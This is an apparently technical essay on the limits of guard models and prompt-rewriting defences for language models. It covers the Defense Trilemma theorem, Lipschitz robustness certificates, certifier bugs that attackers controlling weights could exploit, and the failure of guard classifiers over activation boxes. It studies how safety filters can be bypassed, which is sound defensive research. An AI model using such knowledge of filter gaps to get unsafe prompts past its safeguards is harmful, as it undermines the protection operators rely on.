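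In the poster example, suppose the unsafe score of the prompt for n km/h is (n − 20)/180, which rises evenly from 0 at 20 km/h to 1 at 200 km/h. With a threshold of 0.22, the guard allows 59 km/h (score 0.217) and blocks 60 km/h (score 0.222), although the score rises by about 0.006 between them, the same as for every other extra km/h. On real text, the score can also jump past the threshold after one edit, say from 0.31 to 0.74, because no string lies between the original and the edited version.

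### Closeness in place of tolerance

Some philosophers think that vague words behave like the score rather than the verdict. Smith (2008) argues in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* that an accurate theory of vagueness needs degrees of truth, which he represents as numbers from 0 (false) to 1 (true). He replaces tolerance with a weaker principle, closeness. Under closeness, if two things are very similar in the respects that matter for a word, then the sentences applying the word to them are very similar in truth. For example, if a man gains an ounce, "he is thin" may become very slightly less true.

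Closeness differs slightly from continuity because it uses one standard of "very similar" throughout, while continuity lets the permitted change in the input shrink towards zero near an awkward point. Closeness also counts only relevant similarities. "Can I plug my computer in here?" and "Can I plug my finger in here?" are a few edits apart but differ greatly in what matters for safety, so closeness allows their scores to differ greatly too. Weatherson (2004), in *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness*, notes that Smith never defines the relevant respects precisely, though the idea is clear enough for a word like "tall", where only height matters. Nobody has a comparable list of the respects that matter for "safe".

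Smith's theory can also explain why the sorites persuades people. Let "the n km/h poster is safe" be true to degree 1 − (n − 20)/180. Smith gives "if A then B" the degree of B or one minus the degree of A, whichever is larger, and gives a statement about every n the lowest degree among its instances. The premise that a safe poster stays safe when the speed rises by 1 km/h then has degree 0.5, which its instances reach at around 110 km/h. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, explains that Smith lets people assert any sentence with a degree of at least 0.5 but draw inferences only from sentences above 0.5, so they can assert this premise but can't reason from it.

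Smith objects that if there are only two truth values, every sorites series contains a jolt, where a statement is true of one case and false of another that barely differs from it. He doesn't think a third value helps, since no value can be very close to both truth and falsity. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance and Degrees of Truth*, reply that a third value does remove the jolt if it covers cases where a speaker may answer either way, because the last clear case and the first middle case then get the same answer on most occasions. The jolt remains if the third value stands for a separate response, such as "I don't know". A guard's abstention is a separate response of this kind.

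Weatherson doubts that the truth of a vague statement must change gradually. In his example, two people have loosely agreed to meet for lunch soon after midday. "He's late" might jump from 0.6 true to 0.8 true exactly at quarter past, because people pay attention to the markings on a clock, yet "late" is still vague. Safety policies also have thresholds like this. A guard's score for some requests might reasonably jump when the user's stated age passes 18, and it would be odd to smooth out that jump just so that similar inputs get similar scores.

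Degrees of truth don't remove every boundary. Williams points out that Smith's rule still separates sentences above 0.5 from the rest, and that intuitively no fact settles where this line falls. Smith answers that a language has many acceptable interpretations, which put the line in different places, and that this is distinct from vagueness. Fermüller (2010), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, describes how this divides the old worry into a location problem and a jolt problem. An operator solves the location problem for a guard by choosing a threshold. The jolt is harder to remove, because the verdict still jumps when the system must either send a reply or withhold it.

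### Buridan's principle

A decision process built from continuous parts never jumps, but however long it runs, some inputs leave it undecided. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) shows this with an old puzzle about a donkey that stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose the bales are at 0 and 1, and let A_t(x) be the donkey's position at time t if it started at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. If A_t(x) is continuous in x, it must also take values between 0 and 1, so some starting positions leave the donkey between the bales at time t. This holds for every t, including times long enough for the donkey to starve.

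Lamport's general principle is that nothing can make a discrete decision, based on a continuous range of inputs, within a bounded time. It is based on the assumption that physical mechanisms are continuous. A continuous mechanism must either allow intermediate outcomes or sometimes take extremely long to decide.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how long a decision takes. In the model, y measures how far the mechanism leans towards one option or the other and grows at a rate equal to its own size, and the decision is final when y reaches 1 or −1. Starting from y₀, this takes ln(1/|y₀|) units of time, which is 4.6 units from 0.01 and 13.8 units from one millionth. From 0, the decision is never made. If the starting points are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a share e^(−t) is still undecided at time t. Lamport reports the same exponential decline for well-designed circuits, and engineers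 make failures negligible by allowing a little extra time.

Lamport argues that a rule for undecided cases, which people usually propose when they hear of the principle, requires another discrete decision. A driver told to stop at a railway crossing if he can't tell whether there is time to cross before the train must first decide whether he is undecided. The objection to abstention was similar, since a third output created new boundaries. Random noise doesn't help either. Vibrations make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but if the ball starts in a random position, they are as likely to keep it from falling as to knock it off.

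The principle mostly does not apply to a guard model on a digital computer. The model's input is a string of bits, and the circuits normally read a bit only when its voltage is clearly in the range for 0 or the range for 1. The guard can therefore compare a score of 0.4999 with a threshold of 0.5 as quickly as it compares a score of 0.1. Lamport says the difficulty arises where a computer takes input from the outside world, for instance when it reads a signal that another device is changing, or turns a video picture into numbers. He thinks that before designers recognised the problem, some computers probably failed once or twice a week because of it. Away from those points, the guard always produces a verdict in time, with the trade-off that two almost equal scores can receive opposite verdicts.

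The principle may matter more for the people who review a guard's borderline cases. Lamport mentions two psychological models of binary choice in which decision time grows without limit as the stimulus approaches the point where the correct answer changes. If the models are right, an operator who sends reviewers only borderline cases gives them the cases that take longest to decide.

### The Defense Trilemma

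Some defences rewrite the prompt before the main model reads it, instead of giving a verdict on it. If the rewriting is continuous, similar prompts have similar rewrites, and one might hope that no prompt falls on the wrong side of a jump. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that such a defence cannot have all the properties its designer would want. They use the following definitions:

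- X is the space of prompts. It is connected and Hausdorff, which means that any two different points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap.
- f is a continuous function from X to the real numbers, the deviation score, which measures how far the main model's behaviour on a prompt departs from what its developers want. (Here f is a score and not a verdict.)
- τ is the threshold. A prompt x is safe if f(x) < τ, unsafe if f(x) > τ, and on the boundary if f(x) = τ. At least one prompt is safe and at least one is unsafe.
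- D is the rewriting map, which turns each prompt x into another prompt D(x).

D *preserves utility* if D(x) = x for every safe prompt x. D is *complete* if f(D(x)) < τ for every x in X.

**Theorem (boundary fixation).** If D is continuous and preserves utility, there is a point z with f(z) = τ and D(z) = z.

The proof has five steps:

1. The set of points that D leaves unchanged is closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points. If points that D leaves unchanged approach some z, then by continuity their rewrites approach D(z). But each rewrite is the point itself, so the rewrites also approach z. In a Hausdorff space they can't approach two different points, so D(z) = z.
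2. D leaves every safe point unchanged. By step 1, it also leaves every limit of safe points unchanged.
3. The set of safe points is open because f is continuous. It is neither empty nor the whole space. In a connected space, no such set is both open and closed, so the safe set is not closed.
4. Some point z is therefore a limit of safe points without being safe itself. Since f is continuous and stays below τ on the safe points, f(z) ≤ τ. Since z is not safe, f(z) ≥ τ. So f(z) = τ.
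5. By step 2, D(z) = z. So f(D(z)) = τ, which is not below τ, and D is not complete.

Continuity, utility preservation and completeness therefore can't all hold, which is the trilemma. Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, so the remaining question is how much the theorems imply for real defences.

Any two of the three properties are compatible. Take X to be the interval from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. A map that leaves x alone below 0.5 and sends everything else to 0 preserves utility and is complete, but it jumps at 0.5. A map that sends every prompt to one fixed safe prompt is continuous and complete, but does not preserve utility. Less extreme losses of utility are common in practice. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that defences against instructions hidden in the material a model processes also impair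 the model's handling of harmless text that looks like instructions.

### At the threshold or above it

The boundary point z makes D incomplete, but an incomplete D may still never produce an unsafe prompt. For example, let X be the real line, with f(x) = x, τ = 0 and D(x) = min(x, 0). This D leaves negative numbers unchanged and sends all the others to 0. It is continuous and fixes every safe input, and none of its outputs score above τ, so by the definitions above it never produces an unsafe prompt. It is incomplete only because completeness requires scores strictly below τ, and some of its outputs score exactly τ.

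An operator could deal with this by setting the threshold below the level where real harm begins. If that level is 0.01, a threshold of 0 keeps every output of D below it, but D will also alter some harmless prompts with scores between 0 and 0.01. Bhatt and colleagues accept this point, and their first practical recommendation is to set τ where the model's behaviour is still benign.

They also weaken the demand that D leave safe prompts unchanged, since a real rewriter might rephrase them. If D may alter safe prompts but must keep their scores the same, it still maps some boundary point to an output with a score of exactly τ. If D may change the scores of safe prompts by up to ε, then some boundary point z has f(D(z)) ≥ τ − ε. For any ε above 0, this no longer rules out a complete defence, although Bhatt and colleagues say the impossibility result still holds under this relaxation. On the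 real line, for example, D(x) = min(x, 0) − ε is continuous, changes every safe score by exactly ε, and gives every output a score of −ε or less. The trilemma therefore requires D to keep safe scores exactly the same.

The obstacle can be much more serious when safe prompts surround the unsafe ones. Suppose X is a disc of radius 1, where the prompts within 0.5 of the centre are unsafe and the rest are safe. A continuous D that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must then have every point of the disc among its outputs, including the most unsafe one. If D missed some point p, one could push each output directly away from p until it reached the rim. That would give a continuous map from the disc to its rim that leaves the rim in place, but by a standard theorem of topology, no such map exists.

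Lamport uses a related argument about an aeroplane that cannot stop and must get past a balloon. If it passes on the correct side whenever it starts far enough to the left, to the right, above or below, then from some starting points it hits the balloon. A continuous map can move all the unsafe prompts on the line to the same edge, but on the disc it would have to move them outward in every direction, which would break its continuity in the middle. Boundary fixation holds in both cases, so a designer can't use it to determine which one applies.

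### The Lipschitz band and the persistent unsafe region

Two further results describe what happens near z, and both need X to have a distance d. The first assumes that f is L-Lipschitz and D is K-Lipschitz, which means that f changes by at most L times the distance between two prompts and D stretches distances by at most a factor of K. Then for every x,

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L·K·d(x, z).

Since D(z) = z, the rewrite D(x) is at most K·d(x, z) from z, so the score can fall by at most LK·d(x, z) between z and D(x). With L = 2 and K = 1.5, for example, D can't bring a prompt 0.01 from z more than 0.03 below the threshold τ. The bound still allows every rewritten prompt to be safe.

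Bhatt and colleagues add that the band of prompts with scores from τ − ε to τ has positive volume. Nearly all of these prompts are safe ones that D leaves alone because it preserves utility, so the positive volume does not imply a sizeable failure. The guaranteed volume, that of a ball of radius ε/(4L) inside the band, is also small in high dimensions. With ε = 0.1 and L = 1, the ball has a length of 0.05 in one dimension but a volume of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in ten.

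The other result is the only one of the three that leaves prompts strictly above the threshold. It uses a third constant, ℓ, the largest change in score per unit of distance that D moves a prompt:

ℓ = the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of |f(D(x)) − f(x)| / d(D(x), x), over all x that D moves.

D moves x by at most (K + 1)·d(x, z), because the distance from x to D(x) is no more than the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to D(x). So D lowers the score of x by at most ℓ(K + 1)·d(x, z). Any prompt with

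f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1)·d(x, z)

is therefore still unsafe after rewriting. If there is one such prompt, there is a whole region of them with positive volume, because f is continuous. Such prompts exist if the score rises from z in some direction at a rate G greater than ℓ(K + 1).

This condition is demanding. Since f is L-Lipschitz, f(x) is at most τ + L·d(x, z), so if ℓ = L the region is empty for every K. Bhatt and colleagues call this the isotropic case, where the score is as steep in the directions D moves prompts as in any other. The example on the real line is isotropic, with G, ℓ and K all equal to 1, so the condition would require 1 > 2. For the region to exist, the score must rise steeply in one direction while D moves prompts in directions where the score changes more slowly. Since ℓ and K depend on D, the theorem mostly describes defences that push prompts in an ineffective direction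 or not far enough. If a designer raises K to G/ℓ − 1 or more, the theorem no longer predicts a failure, but it doesn't guarantee success.

Bhatt and colleagues tested the prediction on scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They arranged prompts on a grid by two features of their wording, which filled 82 cells, 66 of them unsafe. Each simulated defence then moved cells around this map of scores:

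| Simulated defence | Cells predicted to stay unsafe | Cells that stayed unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 66 | 66 |
| Smooth, almost sideways to the slope | 3 | 68 |
| Up to 1 grid step | no useful prediction | 55 |
| Up to 5 grid steps | no useful prediction | 3 |
| Up to 8 grid steps | no useful prediction | 0 |

The first row tests little, since a defence that does nothing leaves every unsafe prompt unsafe. The second row is a real test, and all 3 cells predicted to stay unsafe did so. However, that defence was unlikely to work well, because it moved cells at 89.5° to the direction in which the score fell fastest. The theorem doesn't cover the stepwise defences, which are discontinuous. With a long enough reach, they cleared every unsafe cell.

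### Whether the theorem applies to text

The theorem does not apply directly to text, because real prompts are strings, and a set of separate strings is not connected in the topological sense. Every map on such a set is also trivially continuous. Bhatt and colleagues show why connectedness matters with a space of just two points, one safe and one unsafe, where a map that sends both to the safe point has all three properties.

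Their first answer is to extend the observed scores to a continuous space. If a tester has scored finitely many prompts in a connected metric space, the Tietze extension theorem guarantees a continuous f that agrees with all the scores, and boundary fixation applies to that f. *From Discrete to Continuous*, a companion web page to the paper, gives the example of four prompts with scores of 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95 and a threshold of 0.50. It concludes that a benchmark with one safe and one unsafe prompt is enough for the impossibility to hold for every continuous defence.

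This is correct, but the boundary point need not be a prompt that anyone can write. Suppose the four prompts lie at their scores on the interval from 0 to 1, so that f(x) = x. Let D(x) be x up to 0.5, 1 − x from 0.5 to 0.7, and 0.3 above that. This map is continuous. It leaves both safe prompts unchanged and sends both unsafe prompts to 0.30, the position of the second safe prompt. The only point whose rewritten score is not below the threshold is 0.5, where there is no prompt. The continuous theorem is more relevant to a defence that adjusts embeddings or activations directly, because intermediate points are then possible inputs to the next stage of the network. Even then, real prompts may not produce any vectors on the boundary.

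The second answer is a separate theorem for finite sets, which does not require continuity. Suppose D preserves utility on a finite set of prompts that contains both safe and unsafe ones. If D never sends two different prompts to the same output, every unsafe prompt keeps a score of at least τ. A complete D must therefore send at least two different prompts to the same output.

To prove both parts, suppose a defence D turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt v. Since v is safe, D leaves it alone, so D(v) = v. But D(u) = v as well, so D has merged two different prompts. A defence that never merges prompts therefore can't make any unsafe prompt safe, and a complete defence has to merge some.

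*Discrete Impossibility*, another companion page, gives a considerably weaker result for finite sets, although it presents it as the same impossibility. The result allows a complete defence that leaves every safe prompt unchanged. It rules out only a defence that does this without merging prompts, which few operators would want. Replacing a dangerous request with a harmless one is supposed to make the main model treat the two alike, and Bhatt and colleagues themselves say that merging is how such a defence works, not a failure. The main model therefore can't distinguish a rewritten attack from a prompt that was harmless to begin with, so an operator who wants to record attacks must do so before the defence rewrites them.

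### Which defences the trilemma covers

The trilemma covers defences that continuously rewrite inputs and pass the result to the main model. *Limitations & Counter-examples*, a third companion page, lists what the trilemma leaves out: blocklists and hard classifiers, systems that reject a prompt instead of rewriting it, filters on the model's outputs, safety training, changes to the model's architecture, thresholds that vary with the prompt, and human review. The paper's introduction includes input classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the structure it studies, but the scope statement that follows excludes discrete classifiers.

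The result covers random rewriting only in part. If the average score after rewriting varies continuously with the prompt and equals f on safe prompts, then the average is exactly τ at some boundary point. At that point, the rewritten prompt either always scores τ or sometimes scores above it. The result does not cover a random defence whose probability of rejecting a prompt jumps at some point.

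The theorem does not cover an ordinary guard model, for the same reason. The guard either lets a prompt through or blocks it, and if blocking means giving the main model a fixed harmless prompt instead, the corresponding D jumps at the threshold τ. The trilemma therefore does not show that a guard must let something unsafe through, although such filters may face other, computational limits. The guard's verdicts still jump at τ even though the trilemma does not apply.

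## Guaranteed stability from margins and Lipschitz bounds

Although a guard's verdicts jump at the threshold, its verdict on an input is stable if the input's score is some way from the threshold and cannot change too fast. A Lipschitz constant K limits the change in score per unit of distance between inputs, which continuity alone does not. If the score differs from the threshold by a margin m, the verdict cannot change within a distance of m/K. For example, if a guard with a threshold of 0.5 and a Lipschitz constant of 4 gives an input a score of 0.62, its verdict stays the same under every change to the input shorter than 0.12/4 = 0.03.

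### The certificate

Many classifiers compute one score for each class and choose the class with the highest. A guard that compares its raw outputs for Yes and No does the same. Let F(x) be the list of scores for an input x, and suppose that F has Lipschitz constant L, so that

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

for every input x and every change δ. The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which we can measure in several ways. The p-norm adds up the p-th powers of the entries' sizes and takes the p-th root. For p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean length, and for p = ∞ it is the size of the largest entry. Each p has a conjugate exponent q, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the tutorial by Brau and colleagues, the central theorem is that the verdict at x cannot change within the radius

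r(x) = (top score − runner-up) / (L · 2^(1/q)).

To prove it, compare the top class y with any other class j:

1. A change δ to the input moves the list of scores by some Δ, and ‖Δ‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.
2. The lead of y over j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. By Hölder's inequality, this is at most 2^(1/q)·‖Δ‖. (The factor 2^(1/q) is the q-norm of the list with 1 in place y, −1 in place j and 0 elsewhere.)
3. The lead therefore shrinks by at most 2^(1/q)·L·‖δ‖. While this is less than the original lead, y stays ahead of j. Every other class starts at least as far behind as the runner-up, so y stays ahead of them all.

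For Euclidean distance (p = q = 2), the factor is √2. With scores of 3 and 1 and L = 4, the radius is 2/(4 × 1.41), or about 0.35. The √2 comes from the smallest change that makes the two scores tie, in which the top score falls from 3 to 2 and the other rises from 1 to 2. This change, (−1, 1), has length √2. Since F stretches distances by at most 4, the input must move at least √2/4 ≈ 0.35 to produce a tie. If the perturbation limit instead applies to each entry separately (p = ∞), the factor is 2, and a constant of 4 in that norm gives a radius of 0.25.

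A large lead makes a verdict stable only if the Lipschitz constant L is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 towards the boundary was enough to remove it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.34.

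### From layers to a whole network

To use the formula, we need L or an upper bound on it. A network applies its layers one after another, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the whole network's constant. A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W stretches distances by at most a factor of the spectral norm of W (its largest singular value). The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, never increases a distance, so its constant is 1.

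These products grow quickly with depth. Twelve layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of 1.5¹² ≈ 130. With the same scores of 3 and 1, the radius falls from 0.35 to 2/(130 × 1.41), or about 0.011. To keep the product at 4, each of the twelve layers would need a constant of about 1.12.

The product can also be far above the true constant, because one layer may shrink the direction that another stretches. Suppose the first layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. A certificate based on 4 is still valid, but its radius is a quarter of what the true constant would give. Finding a network's exact constant is computationally hard, so in practice people use upper bounds.

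A local constant, which covers only the neighbourhood of one input, might do better, but the certifier must compute a new one for every input, whereas it can compute a global constant once in advance. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* proves that using a global constant need not reduce certified accuracy. For any finite set of points that a classifier can certify with local constants, some other classifier gives the same verdicts on those points and can certify all of them with a single global constant. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find that classifier.

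### Building networks with a known constant

Rescaling the scores does not improve a certificate. Dividing them all by 4 lowers L from 4 to 1, but it also reduces the scores of 3 and 1 to 0.75 and 0.25, so the radius is still 0.35. To increase the radius, the leads must grow relative to the constant. Designers usually give every layer a constant of 1, which fixes the whole network's constant at 1, and then train for large leads.

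Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input, are well suited to this because they preserve all lengths. Their constant is exactly 1, and they shrink no direction, so the product over layers is much closer to the true constant. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them. The oldest adds a penalty to the training objective, proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only when W is orthogonal. This brings the weights close to orthogonal but does not strictly guarantee a constant of 1. A stricter way is to compute W from unrestricted parameters θ with a formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which gives an orthogonal matrix for every θ. The third way changes the training algorithm, so that each update moves W along the set of orthogonal matrices and never leaves it. (Randomized smoothing obtains a Lipschitz bound for any network by adding noise to the input, with no restriction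 on the weights.)

The training objective can encourage large leads by penalising every example whose lead is below L·√2·ε, where ε is the desired radius. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* gets a similar effect by treating abstention as an extra class. Abstention is never the right label in the training data, so ordinary training pushes the network towards leads that it can certify.

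In principle, a Lipschitz constant of 1 still allows a wide range of functions. Brau and colleagues report proofs that suitable networks of this kind can approximate any single-output function with constant 1 arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. A guard's unsafe score is a single-output function. But as with any correct classifier, the certificates must be small wherever safe and unsafe inputs are very close together.

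### Certified accuracy on images

Such networks have achieved their best results on images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) trained networks of up to two billion parameters with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in Euclidean distance. They avoided attention, the central operation of language models, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Instead, they used a simple operation that shifts parts of the image data sideways. The last column below gives the share of test images that a network both classified correctly and certified at the stated radius.

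| Images | Radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.14 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR figures come from networks also trained on artificially generated images. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training data added about 5% to certified accuracy.

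These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.14 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.0025, which is less than one of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. The certificate also covers an attacker's change of the same length concentrated on a few pixels. Training for a larger radius reduces accuracy even on unaltered images. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for the radius of 1, and it classified 41% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 57% for the network trained for 0.14.

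### Errors in the certifier

A bug in the program that computes a robustness certificate can make the certificate wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in the published code for *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. One made the computed Lipschitz constant far too small for models with small weights. Someone who controlled a model's weights could exploit this to make a fragile model look robust. For a model that classified handwritten digits, the program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found changes within that radius that altered the model's classification of 8,682 of the certified images.

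Another bug made the program certify every radius for any input whose scores were all equal, although a lead of 0 gives a certified radius of 0. The third bug was that rounding could turn a tiny Lipschitz constant into 0, so that any positive lead was enough to certify any radius.

Tobler and colleagues also point out a weakness in how the code estimated spectral norms. It used the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. This method approaches the true norm from below, so if it stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. Their own program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM n times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes the 2ⁿ-th root of that.

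A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has norm 2. Starting from the vector (1, 1), the power method gives 1.581, then 1.955, then 1.997. Gram iteration gives 2.236, then 2.031, then 2.001. Both soon come very close to 2, but only the Gram iteration values are safe to use in a certificate, because they are never below the true norm.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it issues a certificate only when the verdict is locally robust. It issued almost as many certificates as the older, unverified program did on the same networks. On a digit classifier with a radius of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of test images, compared with 95.76% for the older program. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.14, 36% of images were both correctly classified and certified, 0.22 percentage points below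 the older program's figure. The main limitation was the network, because the verified program handled only a simple type, which classified just 58% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The proof still assumed that the network computes with exact real numbers. Real hardware rounds, and rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a network running on real hardware is not Lipschitz. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) found pairs of inputs that contradicted the verified program's certificates. For ordinary models in 32-bit arithmetic, the pairs were between 0.00000004 and 0.000002 apart, which is too close to matter in practice. For the same models in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common for language models, they were between 0.0004 and 0.009 apart.

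The problem is more serious if an attacker controls the weights. Murray altered a CIFAR-10 model so that rounding errors became large while its accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. At the standard radius, at least 370 of the altered model's certificates for ordinary test images, or 7.9%, were false. Murray's new certifier requires the lead to exceed the most that the change in the input could remove, plus a new term that bounds the rounding error at every point within the radius. It rejected all the certificates that Murray had shown to be false, and on most of the models it certified nearly as many images as the test without that term.

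### Why attention has no finite constant

Nearly all guard models are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The product of layer constants can be infinite for a transformer because of its attention layers, which replace each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights depend on products between token vectors, so a small change in one token can shift weight between other tokens whose vectors are very far apart.

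Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with values t, a and −a. In the simplest form of attention, the output for the first token is an average of the three values, with each value v weighted in proportion to exp(t·v). At t = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. If t increases slightly, weight moves from −a to a, and the output rises at a rate of (2a² + 1)/3. This rate is 67 for a = 10 and about 6,700 for a = 100. No finite constant bounds it for every a, so this form of attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves the same for standard attention in general, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the result usually holds whether a layer has one attention head or several.

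The Lipschitz constant is finite if the token vectors are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is a mild restriction, because a real model has finitely many possible inputs, and a finite set is always bounded. But the constant may be too large to give a useful guarantee. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that for vectors within a fixed radius, the constant of an attention layer grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens, and that in the worst case it does grow about this fast over a certain range of lengths. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 therefore makes the bound for one layer ten times larger, and the bound for the whole model is the product of the bounds for its layers.

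Bounds fitted to actual inputs are tighter. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound that depends on how a layer distributes its attention among the tokens. This bound was tighter than earlier ones for a large image transformer on 5,000 ImageNet images, although in theory it grows faster with the number of tokens. It applies to individual layers, so certifying a whole model would require combining the layer bounds.

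Other researchers have changed attention itself. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* replaces the products between tokens with squared distances, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant when two of the layer's weight matrices are equal. Brau and colleagues note that this bound gets worse as the text gets longer. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer with a constant of 1 for changes to one token while its context stays fixed. The constant for changes to the context is also finite, but it depends on the size of the input region and the depth of the network. An edit to a prompt usually changes the context of all the other tokens, so the second constant matters too.

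Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how much accuracy a language model loses under such limits. They kept the weights of a 145-million-parameter transformer within set limits throughout training. With an overall bound below 10, the model reached 21% accuracy in predicting internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unrestricted model. They matched the unrestricted model only by letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. With a lead of 2, that bound gives a radius of roughly 10⁻²⁶⁴, far below the smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

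The model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ was probably much less sensitive than that bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unrestricted model, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that it operates far from the worst case. But a certificate has to cover the worst case, so a stronger guarantee would require proving a tighter bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional image networks.

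### Counting edits instead of distance

Even a good radius around a sentence's embedding would mostly cover points that correspond to no sentence. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid this by measuring the Lipschitz constant in single-character edits. They bound how far one edit can move the sequence of character embeddings, then multiply by a constant for each layer of the network. The result, G, is the most that one edit can reduce the top class's lead. The number of certified edits is the lead divided by G, rounded down. With a lead of 2 and G = 0.8, no two edits can change the classification.

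One method trains small convolutional networks to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in edit distance. On AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, the network classified 38.8% of items correctly with a certificate that no single-character edit would change the classification. For any two edits, the figure was 13.9%. These certificates cover real strings, including every typo of one or two characters, and each takes one run of the network. They do not cover paraphrases, which usually take far more than two edits, and the method does not apply to transformers.

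### Guard classifiers in activation space

Kezins and colleagues set aside most of the transformer and verify only its last step. The transformer turns a prompt into a vector x of activations, and a final layer, the classification head, computes the unsafe score

f(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights and b is a number. Kezins and colleagues collected the activation vectors of known harmful prompts and drew a box around them, with a lowest value l_i and a highest value u_i for each coordinate i. They then checked whether the guard labels every point in the box unsafe. Since σ always increases with z, it is enough to find the lowest z in the box:

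z_min = Σ min(w_i·l_i, w_i·u_i) + b.

Each coordinate contributes a separate term to the sum, so minimizing every term gives the lowest total, z_min. The term for coordinate i is lowest at l_i if w_i is positive and at u_i if w_i is negative. The box passes if σ(z_min) is above the threshold. The check is exact and takes one pass through the coordinates, even for a guard with billions of parameters, because it uses only the head.

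Kezins and colleagues trained three guards, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and the more recent Llama-3.1-8B. They drew the boxes from 10,000 harmful examples in ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of toxic and harmless text. They rotated the coordinates before drawing each box so that it fit the data more tightly, and also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of examples. They tested each guard with a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error, and with one low enough to catch all 100 harmful examples in a separate test set. Every configuration failed because the guard always labelled some point in a box safe. The Llama guard failed too, although it had classified 98.5% of 200 test examples correctly.

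They also replaced the boxes with a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the same activations. For a single component with mean μ and covariance Σ, z is normally distributed with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw, which makes it easy to calculate the share of the distribution that the guard labels unsafe. At the balanced threshold, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT.

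Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but also raised false alarms on 100 harmless test examples from 6 to 59. These shares are not certificates in the strict sense, nor are they detection rates, since BERT caught 86 of the 100 harmful test examples at the threshold where its share was 55%. The fitted cloud may therefore describe the distribution of BERT's scores poorly.

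### Whether a failing point is a real text

A box can fail even if the guard correctly labels every prompt used to draw it. Suppose the guard reads two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and two harmful prompts have activations (1, 0) and (2, 3). Their values of z are 2 and 1, so their unsafe scores are 0.88 and 0.73, both above a threshold of 0.5. But the smallest box around these two points also contains the corner (1, 3), where z is −1 and the score is 0.27. The box fails because of this corner, even though there may be no text that produces those activations.

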